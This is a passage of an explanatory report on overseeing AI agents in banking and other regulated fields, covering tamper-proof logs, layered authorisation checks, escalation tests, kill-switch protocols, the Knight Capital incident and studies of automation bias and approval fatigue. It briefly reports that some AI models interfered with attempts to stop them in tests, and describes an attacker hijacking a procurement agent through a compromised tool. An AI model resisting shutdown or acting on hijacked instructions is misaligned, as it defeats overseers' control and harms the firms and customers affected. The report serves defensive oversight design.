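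The log is only useful if the agent cannot alter it. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has approved it. ASD's manual calls for a central record of every tool the agent uses, every external request and every output, in enough detail for an investigation. The NCSC also recommends recording network traffic and keeping any proxy records.

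Even a complete log can mislead. In another example from the joint guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. Agent logs can also be long and repetitive, so the important entry may be hard to find.

### Authorised but unwanted actions

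An agent may have permission for an action that the firm would not want in the circumstances. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. The permission does not establish whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the firm has suspended refunds for the season. They define the failure as an action α for which

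R_S(α) = Valid and α ∉ I_O

where R_S is the receiving system's access check and I_O is the set of actions that the agent's owner intends. No firm can write out I_O in full, so any system that tries to close this gap has to rely on rules that approximate it.

Kaul and Lan, who work at eBay, propose AgentBound with a third researcher. This program checks three separate sources of authority before each action. The delegated authorisation covers what the agent may do. The "behavioural constitution" is a set of rules signed by the owner, for example on when to ask a person. The "site action contract" describes what the action does on the receiving system, including how visible it is and whether anyone can reverse it. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies.

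The invoice agent's actions might produce these verdicts:

| Proposed action | Authorisation | Constitution | Site contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £3,200 that matches an order | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Pay £3,200 to a supplier with whom the bank is in dispute | Permit | Review | Permit | Review |
| Pay £3,200 by instant transfer, bypassing the queue | Permit | Permit | Review | Review |
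| Change a supplier's account number | Deny | Review | Review | Deny |

Only the last of these would fail an ordinary permission check. A manager's approval can satisfy a review but cannot override a denial, as in the Santander researchers' formula.

AgentBound also covers agents that run when no user is present, such as one that pays invoices overnight. The owner signs a long-term authorisation that cannot itself trigger any action. Before each run, the system uses this authorisation to issue a short-lived permission tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the finance director tightens a rule on Tuesday afternoon, that night's run will follow the new rule without anyone reauthorising the agent.

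After each decision, AgentBound creates a receipt that identifies the action, the exact version of each rule, the three verdicts and the outcome. The agent and then the AgentBound service sign the receipt, so any later change invalidates the signatures. An auditor can retrieve the old rules and run the decision again. This can prove that a bank applied version 3 of its rules to a payment, but not that version 3 was sensible or that the facts supplied were true.

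Kaul and colleagues have published no test results for AgentBound, so the case for it rests on its design. The system cannot detect prompt injection, but it can block a resulting action if a rule forbids it. It also depends on good rules, secure keys and the agent being unable to bypass it.

The planned benchmark compares AgentBound's verdicts with predefined correct answers, first using the authorisation check alone and then adding the other sources. One measure is the escape rate, the share of forbidden actions that the system permits. A system that denied every action would have an escape rate of zero but would be useless. The benchmark's overall accuracy score would count wrongful denials and wrongful permits together as errors. A bank choosing between two systems would need separate figures, because delaying a payment and paying a fraudster have very different costs.

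### Standards that resist code

Every term in the payment rule refers to a number or a record, which is not true of the duty in UK financial regulation to treat customers fairly. A bank might translate that duty into a rule that its agent must refund a late fee if the customer complains within 14 days. This rule is easy to check and probably fair to most people, but not to someone who spent those 14 days in hospital. The bank can add an exception for hospital stays, but then it has to consider bereavement, postal strikes and confusing letters that it sent itself. New cases can still fall outside the rule however many exceptions the bank adds.

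Experts may disagree about the same facts. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) contrasts regulatory advice with mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. A firm therefore has no agreed set of correct answers for testing whether its code is fair.

A firm can divide the standard of fair treatment into parts. Software can check that a letter explains how to appeal, or that a customer received the terms before signing. The firm can let the agent grant refunds but send every refusal to a person, so that the agent's mistakes cost the firm money rather than the customer. For the remaining questions, people can review the agent's work, either before it is used, as Bank of Singapore does with its memos, or afterwards on a sample, as Dayos does with IT requests. These measures make unfair treatment less likely, but passing every check does not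 prove that a customer was treated fairly.

### A test of when to escalate

Sarkar's test system, REGLLM, divides the problem in a similar way. It concerns an agent that answers questions about the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Sarkar drew 16 principles from the FCA's rulebook and grouped them under four headings:

- financial ethics, including fair treatment and suitability
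- regulatory compliance, including accuracy and proper sourcing
- professional responsibility, including recognising the limits of one's competence
- ethical AI, including avoiding harm and bias

The agent has four tools, which let it retrieve passages from the rulebook, cite a provision, give a final answer, or escalate the question to a qualified person. Each test question has a label that indicates whether the agent should escalate it. Questions it should escalate include requests for a legal opinion, a guarantee, or a prediction of what the regulator will do.

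REGLLM scores each attempt with the formula

R = w_v R_v + w_c R_c − λ · [1 if the agent broke a hard rule, otherwise 0]

The terms w_v and w_c weight the two main parts, and λ is the size of the penalty. R_v is the average of four scores that software can calculate: whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer overlaps with their wording, whether it has the right format, and whether the decision to escalate matches the label (1 if it does, 0 if not). R_c is a judge's score for how well the answer follows a sample of the principles, with 1.0 for yes, 0.6 for partly and 0.3 for no.

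R_v is the average of four scores, for escalation, citations, wording and format. An agent that answers a question it should have escalated can therefore still score 0.75 on this part if the other three scores are perfect. A bank that considers such an answer a serious failure would want to give escalation more weight.

While the agent works, a separate program called the supervisor applies fixed rules. It blocks any answer that cites no provision and sends the question to a person. It is also meant to force escalation when a question triggers the principles on competence or uncertainty. Sarkar first tested it on 12 questions with a simple program in place of a language model:

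| Measure | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe actions | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Share of cited provisions that exist | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share of questions needing escalation that reached a person | 0 | 0.67 |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 0 | 0.67 |

Unsafe actions fell from four in 12 to one in 12. The test's settings suggest that three of the 12 questions needed a person. If so, the supervisor caught two of them, missed one, and escalated one question that the agent should have answered itself. That is a small loss of useful work, but the agent was a simple program that completed only one task in 12 without the supervisor, so it had little to lose. An agent that answered most questions correctly could lose more under the same rules.

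The sample is also very small. One unsafe action in 12 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 38 per cent for the true rate. Sarkar wrote the labels from templates without a compliance expert, and describes the work as a demonstration of the method, not a full validation.

Sarkar then tested a small language model on eight questions, in two runs with nominally identical settings. The untrained version escalated all the questions that needed it in one run and half of them in the other, probably a difference of only one question. Extra training to improve the answers appeared to make escalation worse in the first run and better in the second. Training aimed specifically at escalation, which Sarkar tried only in the second run, made no measurable difference. Sarkar concludes that pilots of this size cannot show whether such training works.

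The supervisor never intervened in either run. The citation rule required only that each answer cite a provision, and the model's answers always did. The model also rarely reached a final answer on the questions that it should have escalated but did not. Yet only 50 per cent of the provisions cited by the untrained model existed in one run, and 38 per cent in the other. Having the supervisor look up each citation, as the scoring software does, would have made the rule harder to satisfy, but it still would not have identified questions beyond the agent's competence. To identify those, Sarkar proposes adding a model that judges whether the agent should answer at all, which would first need testing against human experts' decisions.

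## What has to happen when a person stops or overrules an agent?

Stopping the invoice agent does not stop the payments already in its queue. Firms therefore need an override protocol, a written procedure that runs from the first sign of trouble to the decision to switch the agent back on.

### From the trigger to the response

The protocol starts with a trigger, a condition the firm chooses in advance. For the invoice agent, it might be three payments of the same amount to one supplier within an hour. The FSB's final guidance asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Triggers for stopping an agent need to be just as clear, so that staff don't lose time during an incident debating whether it is serious enough to stop the agent. Staff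 should also be free to step in without a trigger, since no list of triggers covers every fault.

The trigger sends an alert to a named person on duty, or to a deputy if that person does not answer. The alert should identify the agent and list what it has done and what work is in progress. Whoever receives it needs authority to act at once. If a clerk must find the finance director before pausing the agent, the pause is delayed further.

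The person on duty then chooses a response:

| Response | Effect | When the invoice agent might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | One proposed action does not go ahead | An invoice is for goods that never arrived |
| Correct | A person changes the action and lets it go ahead | The amount should be £320, not £3,200 |
| Pause | The agent starts nothing new until a person decides | Several identical payments appear and nobody knows why |
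| Restrict | The agent keeps working with fewer permissions | The fault affects only payments in foreign currencies |
| Halt | The agent stops completely | An attacker may be controlling the agent |

Rejecting an agent's action deals with one mistake but does not stop the agent from repeating it. When the cause of the mistake is unclear, pausing the agent is often the best first step because a pause is easy to lift.

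After stopping an agent, staff revoke its access, because a scheduled run or another agent could use any credentials that still work after the program is closed. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them, so the stop switch should cut off access from outside the agent rather than rely on it to shut itself down.

### Unfinished work

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose a bank's agent moves £3,000 from a customer's savings account to their current account by debiting the first and then crediting the second.

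| | Savings account | Current account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | £5,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 |
| After the debit | £2,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| After the credit | £2,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 |

If someone halts the agent after the debit but before the credit, £3,000 is missing from both accounts, and a £1,200 rent payment that afternoon will fail. One second later, the transfer would have finished and the customer would have had all their money. If the transfer was a mistake, the bank could then have moved the money back in the ordinary way.

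Engineers usually prevent this by joining the two steps into a "transaction", which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. This works within one bank's ledger, but not for a task that also involves another bank, an email and a supplier's website, because no single system controls all of them. For such tasks, the firm can mark safe stopping points in advance and let the agent continue to the next one before it stops.

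Waiting for a safe point is dangerous if an attacker controls the agent, so staff should halt the agent immediately and give the unfinished transfer to an employee or an ordinary program with separate credentials. The employee would return the £3,000 to the savings account if the agent had chosen the wrong destination, or credit the current account if the fault had nothing to do with this transfer.

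Sometimes nobody knows whether a step took place, for example because the connection failed before a reply arrived. In *“Canceled” Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen*, a post on a software company's blog, Bartak (2026) recommends that when a message's delivery is uncertain, the system should keep that status on record, check with the sending service and block any automatic resend. The same precautions suit payments, because a clerk who sees an uncertain payment labelled "cancelled" may pay the supplier a second time.

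*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, links "trusted recovery" to completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes. The DFSA regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre. Trusted recovery means restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records, not only getting the service running again. In the transfer example, the bank would compare the agent's log with the balances of both accounts before restarting the agent. Otherwise, the service would be running but the £3,000 would still be missing. The DFSA describes the paper as research, not policy or guidance, so it places no duty on firms.

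### Reversal, records and restarting

Staff then reverse what they can of the agent's completed actions. Bartak distinguishes restoring an earlier state from compensating for something that has already happened. A bank can restore a customer's old credit limit, but it can only compensate for a letter sent to the wrong address, for instance by apologising and offering fraud monitoring.

Restoring a record can also erase changes other people have made since. Suppose the agent wrongly raises a customer's credit limit from £2,000 to £3,000 at ten o'clock. At eleven, an employee speaks to the customer and sets the limit at £2,500. If staff undo all the agent's changes at noon, the limit returns to £2,000 and the employee's decision is lost. Bartak therefore recommends that the operation that restores the record also check that it is still the version the agent left. If the check were a separate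 step, someone could change the record between the check and the restoration.

The firm should record what triggered the override, who chose the response and why, what staff completed, reversed or left in place, and when each step happened. Without the times, the firm cannot tell whether staff were slow to notice the fault or slow to act on it.

Restarting needs stricter conditions than stopping. Before the invoice agent pays anyone again, the bank should find the cause of the fault, test the repair, reconcile the unfinished payments and issue new credentials if the old ones may have leaked. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the restart. The agent could then restart with a lower limit, such as £500 per payment for the first week. If the bank cannot find the cause, it can still restart the agent but restrict it to preparing drafts.

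### What each minute of delay costs

Suppose an insurer's agent updates customer records and sends letters, taking 20 actions a minute. One morning it starts using the wrong policy terms. Staff need six minutes to detect the fault and three to decide on a halt, which takes another minute to have effect. By then the agent has taken

20 × (6 + 3 + 1) = 200 actions

Of these 200, 140 are record changes, all of which staff can reverse. The other 60 are letters that the insurer can't recall.

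| Change to the arrangements | Actions before the agent stops | Actions that stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 |
| Detect the fault in three minutes instead of six | 140 | 42 |
| Decide in 90 seconds instead of three minutes | 170 | 51 |
| Make the halt work in 30 seconds instead of a minute | 190 | 57 |
| Pause the agent automatically on detection, while a person decides | 140 | 42 |
| Limit the agent to 10 actions a minute | 100 | 30 |
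| Hold every letter for 15 minutes before sending it | 200 | 0 |

Each minute saved at any stage prevents 20 actions, six of which would not have been undone. Detection is the best delay to cut here because it is the longest. Even an instant switch would save only one minute, so an insurer that improved only the switch would still send 54 wrong letters.

The hold in the last row works like the invoice agent's five o'clock queue, and it is effective only if halting the agent also stops the waiting letters. A hold would not suit an agent that blocks stolen cards, because a thief could use the card during a 15-minute delay.

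An automatic pause removes the time a person takes to decide, but it also interrupts the agent whenever the alarm is false. An operational resilience group recommends using automation and AI to reduce "organisational latency", as Simmonds (2026) reports in *Operational resilience group publishes guidance for firms using frontier AI systems*. Firms can also save time without new software by authorising the person on duty to pause the agent and by practising the procedure.

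Every action counts equally in these figures, but one letter that reveals a customer's illness to a neighbour may do more harm than the other 59 combined. Staff may also be able to reverse a smaller share of the actions if they wait. The bank can cancel most of the invoice agent's payments at half past four, but very few at half past five.

### Knight Capital and the trading rules

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated systems for much longer than other sectors. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' orders and sent them to trading venues. The router was conventional software, not an AI agent, but the attempt to stop it went wrong in ways that could recur with agents.

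According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the official account by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

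Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, fell behind during busy periods and could not block orders.

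Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Disconnecting the router would also have been disruptive, since it usually handled at least 1 per cent of trading in listed US shares. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this router. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight addressed that particular fault but did not review its controls against erroneous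 orders more widely.

The SEC's order is a legal document, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineering blog post, warns against using the order as a post-mortem. The order is stronger evidence of which controls Knight lacked than of why its staff acted as they did.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the "market access rule" (SEC, 2013). The 2010 rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls each year. Such pre-trade limits can stop bad orders before anyone notices a fault, but only if the orders breach a limit.

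The EU also requires pre-trade limits, and adds an explicit requirement for a kill function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

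ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, permits a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset. For a firm with one unified system, ESMA suggests a button with gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

The kill function cannot reverse completed trades. Stopping earlier would have left Knight with fewer unwanted shares, but still billions of dollars' worth. The EU rules therefore require firms to have separate plans for managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must test these arrangements every year.

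Under the EU requirements, monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, in which time the insurer's agent would take about two actions. When an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. A firm may override its pre-trade limits only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify each override, and a designated person must authorise it.

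### When nobody takes over

A protocol that depends on a person also has to cover the case where that person does not respond. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for automated vehicles, a level 3 vehicle drives itself under certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal-risk condition" without help. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its journey.

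Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, the car must first prompt the driver to take over. The automation stays on after the prompt, because switching it off immediately would leave nobody driving. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down with its hazard lights on.

The safest state depends on the circumstances. A car is usually safer stopped on the hard shoulder than in the middle lane, but pulling over can be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but in this case the taxi should have stayed where it was.

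Under the operational resilience guidance that Simmonds summarises, firms should likewise design agents to "fail safely", but what is safe depends on the job. If nobody answers an alert about the invoice agent, the agent could stop proposing payments while the payment system holds those already queued. For software that controls a patient's drug infusion, stopping could be fatal. A safer fallback might be to continue at the last rate a doctor approved, within fixed limits, and sound an alarm in the ward. Hospital staff have to choose that fallback before they use the software, because there may be no time in an emergency.

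### Who should hold the switch?

The user, the firm, the supplier and the market operator can each stop different things:

| Holder | What they can stop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as a clerk | One task or one agent | Often notices a mistake first | May not know about related faults elsewhere |
| Firm that uses the agent | All its agents and their access | Can deal with unfinished work | May hesitate because a halt costs it business |
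| Supplier of the model or agent | The service to many firms | Can respond to a fault they share | Does not know what each firm's agents have half finished |
| Market operator, such as an exchange | A firm's access to the market | Can act when the firm's own switch fails | Cannot repair the firm's internal records |

The firm should hold the main switch, because it is responsible for the agent's actions and has the most complete records of unfinished work. Users should be able to pause their own tasks without permission. Someone in the firm who does not report to the agent's business team should also be able to halt the agent. The EU trading rules similarly require both the trader and an independent risk function to carry out monitoring.

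Trading rules also require that parties other than the trading firm be able to stop its orders. A broker that lets clients send orders through its systems must be able to stop those orders, using controls separate from the clients' own. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as reproduced in the FCA's handbook, requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member's access on their own initiative or at the request of the member, the financial regulator or, in some cases, the institutions that clear the member's trades. Exchanges must also have a kill function to cancel members' unexecuted orders. They can use it if, for example, a member is technically unable to delete its own orders or the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

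A supplier's switch is harder to use safely, because withdrawing a model while customers are using it may leave a bank with half-finished transfers and a hospital unable to process prescriptions. Contracts should therefore set out how much notice the supplier gives, what happens in an emergency and how customers continue without the model. According to the DFSA paper, defensive actions that protect individual institutions can together amplify disruption. Designers of market-wide switches would also have to account for this risk.

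A wrongful halt at even a single firm can harm people. Staff may miss their wages, and customers may be unable to buy medicine if an agent stops approving card payments. Criminals can also provoke a halt. If three identical payments pause the invoice agent, someone who knows this could send three identical invoices every morning.

A firm can weigh these costs against the harm of waiting. Suppose that halting the insurer's agent when nothing is wrong costs £2,000 in delayed work, and that leaving it running when something is wrong costs £20,000. If p is the chance of a real fault, halting has the lower expected cost when

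20,000p > 2,000(1 − p)

Halting an agent is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is genuine is above about 9 per cent. If a pause would prevent the same harm but cost only £200 when the alarm is false, it is worthwhile above about 1 per cent. Staff should therefore be able to pause an agent on fairly weak evidence and look for stronger evidence before they halt it.

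## Can human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

In recent experiments, people caught from about 5 per cent to more than 90 per cent of a machine's mistakes. The rate depended partly on how convincing the mistakes looked and how many requests people had already reviewed.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the invoice agent asks a manager to approve £9,000 for roof repairs. To catch a mistake, the manager has to know roughly what such repairs cost and see the invoice itself, not only the agent's summary. The manager also needs time to read the invoice, the authority to refuse the payment, and a reason to use that authority. If the bank counts how many requests each manager clears in an hour, managers have less reason to phone the roofer, because checking makes them look slow and they may never hear about a false invoice they approved.

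The FSB's June draft therefore suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggests that staff who did not help design the system should monitor it, since they are likely to be more objective.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with all these advantages may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed it to how people divide their attention.

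In the best-known medical experiment, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product did not exist, and a real one that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

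Training does not remove the problem. In 2025, researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

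No group in that trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing correct advice rather than following wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when doctors give way. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could change their minds. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

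| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small. The researchers also did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible even without the sources. Still, a manager could easily face the same difficulty. If the invoice agent attaches a genuine order number to a wrong payment, the payment looks as though someone has already checked it.

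AI advice did much less harm to pathologists' accuracy in another trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 per cent). In 12 of these, the pathologist adopted the model's error. This is reassuring about that model, but mainly because it was rarely wrong. It made 120 errors in all, and pathologists adopted about one in ten. The overall harm depends on both how often a model errs and how often people follow its errors.

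### Approval fatigue

The doctors in these trials judged only a few cases each, but someone supervising an agent may have to approve hundreds of requests. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

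Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To measure how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. During each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

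Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than with their own code. However, behaviour in real use is consistent with the results, as a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Users are more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39 per cent of plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because the user can compare it with what they wanted, though some of these rejections may only mean that the user changed their mind. A bank might learn more by asking a manager to approve the week's payment plan than by asking about each payment in turn.

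### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have long struggled with people dismissing a machine's warnings without reading them properly. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors when two drugs interact dangerously. One study found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 per cent, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*.

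Many of these overrides are correct. The same review describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure, most often because they planned to measure it again. But overriding can become a habit, and doctors may then also miss the few alerts that matter.

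The share of prescriptions that alerts stop varies widely with the kind of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found that, at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders stopped 1 per cent of 52,146. The rate for mandatory alerts may be high more because they are hard to ignore than because doctors read them carefully.

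Doctors may also override alerts less often when the alerts are more selective. They overrode only 37 per cent of 2,361 alerts about painkillers that were unsuitable for patients with particular genes, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. But the rate was 4 per cent in emergency medicine and 52 per cent in family and internal medicine.

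Approving an agent's request and dismissing an alert are both usually the quickest way for people to get on with their work. If a bank's clerks approve everything, adding warnings may not help, because the clerks might dismiss those too.

### A day's review in numbers

Suppose a clerk reviews 600 of an agent's requests in a seven-hour day. Without any breaks, the time for each is

7 × 60 × 60 / 600 = 42 seconds

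If 1 per cent of the requests are wrong, the clerk sees six mistakes a day. A clerk who catches 60 per cent of them lets 2.4 through on average. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 5.2 would get through.

Suppose the bank instead sends the clerk only the 60 riskiest requests, with seven minutes for each, and lets the agent carry out the others alone. If these 60 contain four of the six mistakes, and the clerk catches 90 per cent of them with the extra time, 0.4 of the reviewed mistakes still get through on average. Adding the two mistakes that nobody reviews gives 2.4, the same total as before.

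What changes is which mistakes get through. If each of the four risky mistakes would cost £8,000 and each of the other two £200, the results are as follows:

| | Clerk reviews all 600 | Clerk reviews the 60 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Mistakes among them | 6 | 4 |
| Share the clerk catches | 60% | 90% |
| Mistakes that get through | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Expected loss per day | £12,960 | £3,600 |

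The clerk also now finds a mistake in about one in 15 requests instead of one in 100, which may make it easier to stay alert.

The gain depends on sorting the requests well. If the 60 contained only two of the £8,000 mistakes and neither of the small ones, the expected loss would rise to £18,000, more than the loss from reviewing every request in a hurry. The bank therefore also needs to check some of the supposedly safe requests.

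### When the machine is more accurate

Human review can also make results worse if the reviewer is wrong more often than the machine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step, as doctors do. It can ask for more information about a simulated case, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

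An override helps only when the doctor is right and the machine is wrong. Suppose a doctor is equally likely to be right whether or not the machine is. In 100 very hard cases, a doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would correct about six of the machine's errors and replace about 53 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Both numbers would be smaller if doctor and machine tended to get the same cases right, but the difference would still be 47.

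A sensible doctor would not overrule the system in every disagreement. A doctor who overruled it in only five cases out of 100, and was right in four of them, would raise accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent. Microsoft's study cannot show whether doctors can do this, because it compared the system with doctors working separately. It also did not measure patients' outcomes or include teams of specialists. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, but that study will also compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones, so it will not test overriding either.

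Trials that do combine doctors and AI give human review modest support at best:

- In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports.
- In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. They were not clearly better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).
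- In the dermatology study, the published percentages imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The physicians, with its help, were right in 82.6 per cent of all their decisions.

The case for a reviewer is stronger when the person has information that the machine lacks. In another study, an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that the model relied on text alone, while doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. A manager may likewise know that the bank cancelled the roof repairs by phone yesterday. Asking reviewers for such facts is probably more useful than asking them to repeat the machine's reasoning. In some fields, the law requires human oversight however accurate the machine is.

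Relying on an agent may also erode the skill needed to check it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on AI for answers may become worse at forming their own diagnoses. Its evidence for this is largely opinion papers and surveys, so it does not establish how much skill people lose or how fast. A bank could have its clerks process some invoices without the agent, to keep them in practice and check that they can still do the work.

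### Ways to improve review

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure how well people review. A firm inserts a request it knows to be wrong and records whether the reviewer stops it. The firm needs to ensure that approving the request does no damage, as in Anthropic's study, where the software changed only the text on the screen to show a dangerous command. It also needs many planted errors, since a reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The studies above used planted errors to measure attention and did not test whether using them regularly improves it.

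A second person can also recheck a sample of approved requests. The FSB suggests spot checks of what generative AI produces. But small random samples are a slow way to find rare mistakes. In the example of 600 requests, a daily sample of 50 approved requests would contain none of the 2.4 remaining mistakes about four days out of five. The firm can sample large payments more heavily, as long as it still includes some small ones.

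The FSB's draft also advises firms to investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but a high approval rate can mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of ordinary requests but stops 18 of 20 planted errors is probably paying attention. Comparing groups of reviewers also helps. For example, the gap between emergency and family doctors in the painkiller study would be a good reason to ask family doctors what is wrong with the alerts.

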